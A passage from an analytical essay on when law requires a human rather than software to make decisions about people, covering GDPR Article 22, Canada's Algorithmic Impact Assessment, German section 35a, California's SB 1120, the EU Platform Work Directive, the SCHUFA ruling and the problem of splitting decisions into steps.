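2. She cannot go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
3. She knows both of these things when she chooses.
4. The option she rejected stays with her as a measure of how her life has gone.

One of her examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry the woman he loved. She uses a separate term, drifting, for making such a change without seeing it as a big decision, for instance in small steps.

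The published version, Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self would have counted the change as a loss, but his later self did not, so it is unclear which of them should set L.

Ullmann-Margalit concludes that decision theory cannot explain how such a choice could be rational. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives several replies. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that statistics about people who have made the same choice can make it rational, even if the person choosing still cannot imagine what the result would be like for her. Richard Pettigrew would use such evidence to assign probabilities to a person's possible future values and then weigh those values together.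 Critics object that no common scale exists for comparing the values of the earlier and later selves.

This dispute affects how an institution should measure harm. According to the encyclopedia, people who suddenly become poor may adapt their preferences to their new circumstances. Asking them years later how much they lost might therefore understate the harm. It would be safer to also consider what they valued before the decision.

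Ullmann-Margalit's definition does not apply directly to rules about human decisions, because it covers only choices that people make about their own lives. She leaves out official decisions that mainly affect others, such as a judge's decision to impose the death penalty, and turning points that come from outside, such as an accident. She excludes these because her subject was the limits of rational personal choice, not because they are less serious.

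A legislator could keep the first two features and apply them to the person on the receiving end. A decision would be big if it transformed someone's life in a way that nobody could later reverse. A long prison sentence would qualify, while a single job rejection usually would not. This test is too demanding to be the only threshold, but it could identify cases where a cost calculation should not be enough to excuse a lack of review. The test alone would not show that a human should decide, because an irreversible mistake is just as bad when a human makes it. The legislator would still need one of the other reasons, such as the defendant's claim to be judged by an equal.

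### A price rise and an account ban

Two cases show how far the measures can diverge. In one, software raises prices by 3 per cent for a million customers who each pay €100 a year. In the other, software bans a seller from the online marketplace where she earns her entire €30,000 annual income.

| Measure | Price rise | Account ban |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to one person in a year | €3 | €30,000 |
| Total loss in a year | €3 million | €30,000 |
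| Reversibility | The company can refund it | The marketplace can restore the account, but her customers may have gone elsewhere |
| WP251 | Probably not significant | Significant |
| Expected-loss rule, person by person | No review | Review, if the reviewer is good enough |
| Transformation of a life | No | Possibly |

The total loss from the price rise is 100 times as large as the seller's, but the seller loses 10,000 times as much as any one customer. The €3 may still matter to someone already short of money. WP251 mentions that prices based on personal data or characteristics could have a significant effect, for example if they are so high that they effectively exclude someone. A 3 per cent rise will seldom do that. Article 22 may not apply to a uniform rise, since the company could impose it without processing anyone's personal data.

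The Italian data protection authority fined a car-sharing company €60,000 after the company set personalised prices based on its users' habits and characteristics. The case fell under the Italian law that implemented the 1995 directive. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the authority relied on the automated profiling of users, but they do not mention how much more anyone paid.

Under the expected-loss rule, the company should not review the rise customer by customer, because each review would cost €20 and prevent a loss of at most €3. It could review the rise once, as a single decision with €3 million at stake. With the earlier error rates, that review would gain €60,000 if the reviewer never overturned a correct decision, and €3,000 if she overturned 2 per cent of correct decisions. Either sum could pay for a manager to check the calculation. These figures treat a mistaken rise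 as a pure loss, but the company keeps the money, so it may have little incentive to check.

For the seller, the same error rates give a gain of €600 if the reviewer never overturns a correct ban and €30 if she overturns 2 per cent of them. Even the lower figure exceeds the €20 cost. The ban also affects the seller far more than it would someone who had opened an account and forgotten about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* that a ban may have no legal or similarly significant effect on some users but may have one on others, for example if they lose money. This guidance, based on the UK's earlier version of Article 22, is narrower than a literal reading of WP251, under which any ban that cancelled a contract would have a legal effect.

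The marketplace therefore needs to know whom it is banning. The ICO gives the example of software that disables any account it flags as a likely bot. If such software disabled 10,000 accounts a month, reviewing all of them would cost €200,000, even if only one belonged to someone who lived on the income. But the marketplace can use its payment records to identify accounts that earn money, and have a human review those bans before they take effect. It would still miss people whose income does not pass through the site, such as a photographer who finds her clients there and invoices them elsewhere. She would need a quick way to tell a human what the ban had cost her.

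## How statutes mark out the decisions reserved for humans

The online marketplace could look up how much a seller earned, but legislators write for millions of people they know nothing about, so they can't base a threshold on how much each person would lose from a decision. Most statutes instead use a stand-in, a feature that is easier to observe than significance and usually accompanies it. Canada's government scores each automated system. In German administrative law the test is whether the authority has a choice, and in a Californian health insurance law it is whether the decision is a refusal. The EU's law on platform work lists the acts that only a human may perform. All four leave out some grave decisions, and an organisation can sometimes avoid the requirement for a human by redesigning its process.

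### Impact levels in Canada

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 Canadian federal institutions. It applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, meaning decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before a department puts such a system into use, it must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system on one of four levels, which determines what a human has to do.

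The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, explains the scoring. The department first answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. It then answers 41 questions about how it manages those risks, worth up to 77 points. These mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, privacy and audit trails. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level:

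| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | As for level I |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Humans intervene at specific points, and a human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | As for level III |

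The last two columns follow the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between levels II and III. They added that at level II and below, humans take part in quality assurance and can override the system, and that at level III and above, humans review its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

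A points system can combine factors that other laws leave out. The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers reversibility, duration, and effects on rights, health and income. Departments must also estimate the harm to people whom an automated system wrongly overlooks. They must publish the results, so outsiders can dispute the answers.

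But much of the score has little to do with what happens to the affected person. The impact questions carry at most 52 points and the question about the type of decision carries 8, while the questions about data carry 55. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about impact and decision type, and scored nothing elsewhere, would get only 60 points, or 36 per cent. That would put the system at level II, where software may decide alone. A real system would probably score some points in the other areas, but a simple program with clean data can harm someone as badly as a complicated one.

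Mitigation can also remove the need for a human decision-maker. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent and falls in level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 48 per cent and the system moves to level II. Consultation and audit trails may well make mistakes rarer, but they don't make them less serious for the people affected. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has never found out how long the effects last scores better than one that knows they last for years.

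Two assessments made with older versions of the tool rated systems at levels that don't require direct human involvement in a decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put a system for managing the employment-insurance workload at level I, with 30 points. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the federal department responsible for public servants' pay, put a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at level II. Not requiring direct human involvement may be reasonable for software that only helps staff work through files, but the order in which files are handled matters a great deal to a claimant with no income.

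The directive covers the early steps of a process much better. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive applies even if the software makes only one decision in a series and an official makes the last one. The guide's examples include software that screens résumés and passes the best candidates to interviews. If the employer with 1,000 applicants were a federal department, it would have to assess its screens. At level III, however, the explicit duty to have a human decide covers only "the final decision", which the manager already makes. The department would also need human intervention points during the process, but the 2023 text does not require one before the second screen rejects anyone.

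The directive does not cover software that only applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. If the government moved a pass mark from a department's internal policy into a regulation, software that screened applicants against it could fall outside the directive, even though rejected applicants would lose just as much. A system's level can also change without any change to the system itself. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the Secretariat has revised the criteria and the scoring method since the directive took effect in 2019.

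### Discretion in Germany

The distinction between applying a fixed rule and using judgement, which is only one part of the Canadian scheme, is central to section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act. The section covers administrative acts, which are binding rulings in individual cases, such as permits or fee notices. According to the text reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue such an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

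Discretion (*Ermessen*) lets the authority choose what to do once it has established the facts, typically because the law uses the word "may". A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) lets it judge whether the legal conditions are met, and courts only partly review that judgement. Examination marks are a standard example.

Ludwigs and Velling explain that Section 35a took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a law to modernise tax procedure. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that most German states have adopted the same rule. The equivalent provisions for tax and social benefits are looser, allowing full automation unless something about the individual case gives an official a reason to handle it. A taxpayer can trigger human handling by explaining unusual circumstances in a field on the tax return. This serves the purpose of a hearing rather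 well, because the cases that officials handle are those where the taxpayer has something to add.

Because a separate legal provision is required, an authority cannot automate a procedure on its own initiative. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* is one such provision. It lets regional public broadcasters issue licence-fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. A fee notice suits automation well because the amount is fixed and an official would have nothing to weigh.

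The German test keeps discretion with the officials to whom the legislature gave it. Lawyers can also usually apply the test by reading the statute, without estimating anyone's losses.

For the same reason, the test does not depend on how much a decision affects someone. A café owner who wants to put two more tables on the pavement will usually need a discretionary permit, so section 35a rules out a fully automated answer. German trade law, by contrast, requires the authority to ban an "unreliable" trader. This leaves the authority no discretion, and because courts fully review what counts as unreliable, lawyers do not treat it as a margin of assessment either. Section 35a would therefore allow software to end a trader's livelihood based on a contestable judgement about her conduct, if a legislature permitted the automation.

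A legislature can also remove the obstacle by changing "may refuse" to "must refuse". It does this openly, and the new rule may be fairer than the whims of individual officials, but no one can then consider an applicant's unusual circumstances.

An authority could instead add a person to the process. Section 35a covers only acts issued "entirely" by automatic means, a phrase that *Germany* (2026) treats as synonymous with "exclusively automated" in the tax code. On a strict reading, a procedure is fully automated only if no person works on the case at any step, so section 35a would not apply if an official opened each file and clicked a button. German law separately requires officials to exercise any discretion they have, so her click would not make the ruling lawful. But a court would have to determine whether she had exercised her discretion, which is much harder to prove than the absence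 of a human.

### Denials and approvals in California

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, whether a human must decide a request for treatment depends on the outcome. A health insurer may let software approve a request by itself. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

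The wording leaves some doubt about whether software may approve requests on its own. One sentence reserves any determination of medical necessity for a licensed professional, and an approval is arguably such a determination. But that sentence refers back to an older provision on who may deny or modify requests, and the ban on software mentions only denial, delay and modification. It would also be odd to make patients wait for a doctor to confirm an approval.

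It makes sense for SB 1120 to require a human for denials but not approvals, because wrongful approvals cost the insurer money and it already has a reason to look for them. It has less reason to look for wrongful denials, which save it money and harm the patient. The rule also saves professionals time. If software can approve 900 of 1,000 requests, they need to read only the other 100. The main drawback is that nobody has to check approvals of useless or dangerous treatment, such as an unnecessary operation.

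SB 1120 requires a doctor's decision only when an insurer refuses care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can also refuse a treatment because the policy excludes it or because the clinic is outside the network. Where it could plausibly describe the same refusal as a matter of medical necessity or of coverage, it has an incentive to choose coverage, which needs no doctor. The statute also has little effect on health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely governs those plans.

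An insurer could avoid denials by changing the request form. Suppose a doctor wants twelve physiotherapy sessions for a patient, but the form allows at most six. She requests six, the software approves them, and the records show no denial. Similarly, if a doctor stops requesting a certain scan because the insurer always refuses it, the records show no new denials.

A rule that reserves only denials for humans works best when approving one person does not mean denying another. The employer's ranking software rejects all the other applicants when it selects ten for the manager. If two patients need a hospital's only intensive-care bed, automating the decision to admit one also automates the refusal of the other. In these cases the rule would reserve the whole choice for humans, and much of the saving from automating approvals would disappear.

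### Named acts in the EU's law on platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, protects people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether or not they are employees. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any other decision of equivalent detriment.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, couriers there generally cannot enforce it against a platform, because an EU directive binds states rather than private companies. As of October 2026, couriers' protection therefore still depends on the country they work in.

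A list of acts is easy to apply. The courier knows when the platform has suspended her account, and the platform has a record of it. Nobody has to work out how much she earned or whether she had other income, which was the difficulty with the marketplace seller. The list also covers people who lose very little, such as a student who delivered pizzas for one weekend and forgot about the account. That seems acceptable because companies and workers can understand the rule without a lawyer.

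But a platform can leave an account open and stop sending work. Suppose a courier receives 60 offers a week, and the software cuts the number by 10 per cent each week. After 20 weeks she gets about seven. She can still log in, so the platform has not suspended her, and no single week's cut looks like a dismissal. A worker who never received an offer is even harder to protect, because she has no earlier income to compare with. An applicant whom the software refused to register has no account that the platform could suspend.

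The directive's drafters knew that the allocation of tasks matters, and they defined automated decision-making systems to include those that affect access to tasks, pay and working time. Workers can obtain an explanation of these systems' decisions and ask the platform to review them, but a human does not have to make those decisions in the first place. A courier can use these rights only after noticing that a decision was made, and apps do not usually tell people about work they were never offered.

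Her lawyer could argue that withholding almost all work is a decision of "equivalent detriment". An open account with no offers pays as little as a closed one, which supports the argument. The platform would reply that it never made such a decision, only thousands of small choices about which courier was nearest or fastest. If a court accepted that reply, platforms would have a reason to leave accounts open with almost no work instead of closing them.

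### Lists and open standards

Article 10(5) combines three named acts with a general phrase, "equivalent detriment". Naming the acts gives certainty in the common cases, where a suspended worker might otherwise have to prove her losses before she could insist on a human. The general phrase leaves room for other claims, and without it the courier would have no argument. But lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, so the more closely a court ties "equivalent detriment" to losing an account, the less it will help someone who still has one.

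Open standards such as "similarly significantly affects" in Article 22 of the GDPR reach further than lists, since a court can apply them to practices that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But someone has to bring a case, and until a court rules, companies will tend to prefer the interpretation that burdens them least. Legislators do most of the work of deciding what a list covers when they write it, whereas everyone who applies a standard has to do some of that work each time. Lists are therefore better for acts that happen often and look alike, such as account suspensions, and standards are better for unusual cases and new practices.

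California's privacy rules and Colorado's legislation list fields of life, such as employment and housing, instead of acts. Such a list covers more decisions, but these include the many trivial ones an employer makes, so the legislator still needs another test to separate them from the important ones.

The four stand-ins would give different answers for the employer's second screen, if each applied to hiring:

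| Stand-in | Must a human make the rejection? | A change that could avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Impact level | Not clearly, even at level III, since the manager makes the final choice | Earn enough mitigation points to reach level II |
| Discretion | Yes, if the screen judges suitability | Replace the judgement with a fixed legal requirement |
| Direction | Yes | Put the requirement in the advertisement, so that people who fail it never apply |
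| Named acts | Only if the list includes rejecting an applicant, or an open phrase covers it | Leave the application open and never consider it |

Some of these changes could help applicants. A clear requirement in the advertisement saves unsuitable people the trouble of applying, and the public can criticize a fixed legal requirement. Leaving an application open forever helps only the employer. To detect that kind of avoidance, regulators need to count the people who never got an answer as well as those who were rejected.

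## What counts as one decision

The Canadian, German, Californian and EU rules all assume that someone can identify the decision. This is hard for the employer's second screen, because its result could be a decision about an applicant or only a step towards the manager's decision. Philosophers have long argued over the related question of how to tell one act from another.

### One act or several

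In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He moves his arm, works the pump, refills the tank and poisons the people inside. Anscombe counts this as one act with four descriptions. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the same view in 1963, using the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler.

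Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would count four acts in Davidson's example. He defines an act as a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and flipping a switch is a different property from alerting a prowler. He also points out that the man alerts the prowler by flipping the switch, but does not flip the switch by alerting the prowler. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if the two were the same act. Davidson's defenders can reply that "by" connects two descriptions of one act.

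Suppose the second screen finds no degree in an applicant's file. It changes a field in a database, takes her out of the queue and ends her chance of the job. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, this is one event, and "the software updated a database" and "the software rejected her" are both true descriptions of it. The employer then can't escape a rule about rejections by calling the event a database update. If Goldman is right, updating the database and rejecting her are different acts, so a rule has to specify which of them needs a human. A rule that names the effect on the applicant works on either view. The two views would differ in practice if a statute imposed a fine for each automated decision, since Goldman would count more of them.

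The five screens are not one decision under either view. They are separate events that run at different times, so counting them together requires a further reason.

Both theories are also about people, who act with intentions. Applied strictly, they imply that the software performs no act, and that the only act was setting the pass marks, which a person did months earlier. "Rejecting everyone who fails" would then be another description of what she did, and no rejection would be solely automated. Huq's requirement that the human judgement come after the software's classification avoids this result.

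Later effects raise a further puzzle. If someone shoots a man on Monday and the man dies on Tuesday, the shooting was a killing, but nobody could have called it that on Monday. Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, compared this to an accordion, because people can stretch the description of an act to include its effects. They usually don't stretch it past another person's free choice. If a credit agency calculates a low score on Monday and a bank officer refuses a loan on Tuesday after weighing everything, it sounds wrong to say that the agency refused the loan. Saying so sounds much less wrong if the bank refuses everyone with a low score.

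### Three legal definitions

Lawyers have tried to define a decision more directly. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) starts from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's definition that deciding about someone ordinarily means adopting "a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards that person". Bygrave distinguished this from the stages that prepare, support, complement or prevent a decision.

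On this definition, the software that parses CVs makes no decisions, because parsing a CV doesn't involve taking a stance on the applicant. The second screen does make decisions, since it treats some applicants as unsuitable. But a stance can also be a preparatory step. A former employer's reference expresses an opinion of an applicant, yet most people would call it evidence for a decision. Bygrave's definition therefore works best together with a test of the stance's effects, like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

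The High Court of Australia gave a narrower definition in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990). The tribunal had found that the businessman Alan Bond was not a fit and proper person, and that the companies he controlled were therefore no longer fit to hold their broadcasting licences. Bond and the companies went to court under a statute that allowed judges to review "decisions". Chief Justice Mason held that a reviewable decision is generally one that a statute provides for and that is final or operative, at least in practice. The finding about the companies qualified because the law made their fitness a condition for keeping the licences, but the finding about Bond himself did not, because it was only a step in the reasoning.

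If *Bond* applied to hiring, the second screen would be a final determination for each applicant who failed it, but only a step towards one for each applicant who passed. This fits the applicants' experience rather well. But Mason was concerned that people might take every stage of an official procedure to court and hold up the administration. A legislator deciding where humans are needed doesn't have that reason to ignore the early stages.

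In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter that appeared to accept about A$839,000 in full settlement, and he paid. The office later demanded further interest. An official had entered information into a system that produced letters from a template, but had not seen the letter before it went out.

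Two of the three judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like an expression, but no official had concluded that Pintarich need not pay the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities now decide, which may involve no human thought. He also thought it unfair for an authority to disown what it had told a citizen because of what its official had or hadn't been thinking.

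The majority's definition would defeat a requirement that humans make certain decisions. If only a mind can decide, software never makes a decision, so a ban on solely automated decisions prohibits nothing. The employer could say that its automated screens had rejected hundreds of people without deciding anything. The majority was not interpreting such a ban, but its reasoning shows the risk of borrowing a definition from another area of law. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's decision.

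### The *SCHUFA* judgment

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores. It estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing her with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

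OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made decisions about contracts. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision.

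The Court read Article 22(1) as applying only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

On the first condition, the Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.

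The second condition was easy to meet once the Court treated the score as the decision, because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. If the Court had looked only at the lender's refusal, it would have had to ask what the lender's staff did.

On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score almost always leads a bank to refuse a loan. Where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score affects the applicant significantly. The Court therefore held that a score that plays a determining role in granting credit is itself a decision.

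In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot remarks that the CJEU seems to have swapped two of its conditions. The Court considered whether the score determined the outcome of the application when it assessed effects, but that question was really about whether there was a decision. The Court's approach does make the concept of a decision depend heavily on consequences, so anything that software calculates about a person could count as a decision if it affects her enough.

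The Court argued in support of its reading that the alternative would let companies circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If the score were only a preparatory act and the lender's refusal the only decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its automated calculation largely determined the result. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" only where there is an automated decision. Even if the lender's refusal was an automated decision, the lender could not explain the score, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

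The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, not only a right to object, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Scores of this kind are therefore unlawful unless an exception covers them. The contract exception fits SCHUFA badly because the company has no contract with the people it scores. German law might authorise the scores, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts because the German provision regulated the use of a score and not its creation.

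The argument from circumvention applies less directly to the employer with 1,000 applicants, because the employer runs the screens itself and can presumably find out why an applicant failed. But the rest of the reasoning fits the second screen better than it fits SCHUFA, because every applicant who fails the screen is rejected, and nobody can make an exception as a bank officer could.

### Objections to treating a score as a decision

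Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that the same score can be a decision for one of SCHUFA's customers and not for another. OQ's score was 85.96 per cent. Suppose SCHUFA sent it to two banks. The first automatically refuses everyone who scores below 90 per cent. At the second, an officer weighs the score against the applicant's salary and savings. SCHUFA would have made an automated decision in the first case but not in the second, although it did the same calculation for both.

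Whether a score counts as a decision can depend on how it is later used, just as whether a shot was a killing depends on what happens afterwards. The more serious difficulty is practical. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Landlords, employers and insurers may all buy it. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however they are later used.

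That would give everyone a clear rule, but it would go further than American law, which requires lenders to disclose and explain scores, whereas Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. It would be better to copy only the duty to disclose, so that people could check their scores in advance, and to apply the prohibition where someone relies on a score.

A broad reading of "decision" may also make the word "solely" redundant. Legislators presumably included it to exempt decisions in which a human takes part, but almost any such decision follows some automated step that a court could call a separate decision. Davis and Schwemer, who wrote before the judgment, reject this objection. They argue that the human's decision remains outside Article 22, while an earlier automated decision in the same process may fall inside it. It is then necessary to identify where in the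 process the decisions occur, a difficulty that Binns and Veale called "locating decisions".

Davis and Schwemer's reply keeps a meaning for "solely", but the word excludes much less than before. They accept that the main test would become how much the automated step affects the person. They consider this an advantage, because nobody would need to judge whether a human's later involvement was "meaningful". But this probably wouldn't save any work, because the effect of a score on an applicant depends on whether the bank officer really considers anything else, so a court would have to examine her role anyway.

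Davis and Schwemer give the example of a search tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding a welfare claim. If the tool only lists past cases, it takes no stance on the claimant, so its output is not a decision under Bygrave's definition. If it also reports that her case closely resembles those that officials refused, its output comes much closer to being a decision. A court that looked only at effects might treat both outputs as decisions, since a misleading list of cases could also lead to the claimant losing her benefit. Bygrave's definition is therefore worth keeping as a limit on the broad reading.

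Credit agencies could also try to avoid the judgment by making every lender promise not to refuse anyone on the basis of the score alone. The Court relied on a finding about what banks did, so a promise that they ignored should make no difference, but it is hard to prove that they ignored it. Suppose a bank refused 985 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Many of them may also have had low incomes, and an officer who never saw the scores might have refused most of them too. A regulator could compare applicants with similar incomes and different scores, but a refused applicant has no access to the bank's records.

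### Cases before and after *SCHUFA*

Some national judges had already considered the steps that came before the final decision. Davis and Schwemer report that, earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that automated processing which preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers fell within Article 22.

Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a score that one organisation both produced and used. The Austrian employment service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they might get. Counsellors were supposed to make the final decision. The court held that the calculation could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back to the lower court to establish whether it did. The reasoning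 can therefore apply within a single organisation, which matters for the employer's screens.

The Court of Justice returned to the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. The ruling dealt with the problem OQ had faced when the company that knew the method refused to explain it.

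### A risk report that leads to an investigation

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, is a harder case than a credit score. It combined data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Analysts at an inspectorate examined the results of an automated comparison and selected the people for whom the system would issue a risk report. A report meant that someone was worth investigating, but it did not stop her benefits or amount to a finding of guilt.

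In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed too little about the system for anyone to check it. The court found that a risk report had no legal effect of its own but significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned. It left open whether a report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision.

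The definitions give different answers for SyRI, depending partly on which outcome one has in mind:

| Test | Failing the second screen | Credit score that a bank follows | SyRI risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance towards a person (Bygrave) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as someone worth investigating |
| Final or operative determination (*Bond*) | Yes | Yes, in practice | Not on fraud |
| Mental process and its expression (*Pintarich*) | No | No | Possibly, if the analysts' selection counts |
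| Determining role (*SCHUFA*) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps for the investigation, but not for its result |

The SyRI report is preparatory if the relevant outcome is the loss of benefits, because an investigator still has to look at the evidence, but it may be decisive if the outcome is the investigation itself. An investigation can be a serious burden even for an innocent person, so it makes sense to count it as a separate outcome. But that alone would not bring SyRI under Article 22, because a court would still have to determine whether the analysts had made a real choice before the system issued the report.

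### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would permit significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations that are now exceptions: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The proposal also states that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

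AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises this as a move away from the general ban. The change from "prohibited unless" to "permitted only where" would not by itself allow any new decisions, but it could matter in court because EU judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The sentence about contracts would have a clearer effect. The employer could no longer lose its case simply because a recruiter could have read the 1,000 applications, though it would still have to explain why rejecting people is necessary for entering into a contract. The proposal did not define "decision", so the employer's screens would raise the same question as before.

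The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, objected early. The Cypriot presidency's first compromise draft deleted the Commission's change, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Later drafts followed it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate from June, mentions five compromise texts in the first half of the year and amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries of that position by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) list changes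 on matters such as pseudonymised data and breach notifications, but none to Article 22. This suggests the Council would keep the article as it is.

It is not conclusive, because the Council has reversed itself on other parts of the package. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) describes how a provision on using personal data for AI stayed in the February draft, was reduced to a recital in May, and returned to the main text in September.

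The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October 2026. It cites the privacy organisation noyb as saying that, on the package as a whole, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser rules, centre-left members have so far defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The Council can begin negotiations with Parliament only once Parliament has a mandate. The current Article 22 continues to apply until a new text agreed by both takes effect.

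## Why dividing a process into steps moves the line

A legislator could avoid arguments about the word "decision" by requiring a human at every step that affects someone badly enough. But the organisation that designs the process also chooses its steps, and it can often make the effect of each one too small for the rule to apply.

### The splitting argument

Suppose a law requires a human to approve any step that costs a person at least €100 a year, and a benefits agency wants to cut a claimant's payments by €900 a year. A human must approve a single cut of €900 or each of nine cuts of €100. If the agency makes ten cuts of €90 instead, software can take away the whole €900 without anyone looking at the case.

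More generally, let T be the threshold and S the total effect of the process. If the agency divides the process into n equal steps, each has an effect of S/n, which is below T whenever

**n > S/T**

The steps can be unequal as long as the largest stays below T. Lowering the threshold makes splitting more work but doesn't prevent it. At €10 the agency would need 91 cuts, which software could easily make. Only a threshold of zero prevents splitting, and then a human has to approve every step that costs anyone anything.

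The argument rests on three premises, and a different remedy denies each of them:

| Premise | In the example | Remedy that denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step threshold: the rule compares each step with T separately | The law looks at each €90 cut by itself | An aggregation rule, which counts related steps together |
| Additive effects: the effects of the steps add up to S | Ten cuts of €90 make €900 | A rule that judges a step by the whole outcome it can determine |
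| Free division: the organisation chooses the number and size of the steps | The agency may make ten cuts instead of one | A rule that fixes the unit in advance, or forbids splitting to avoid the threshold |

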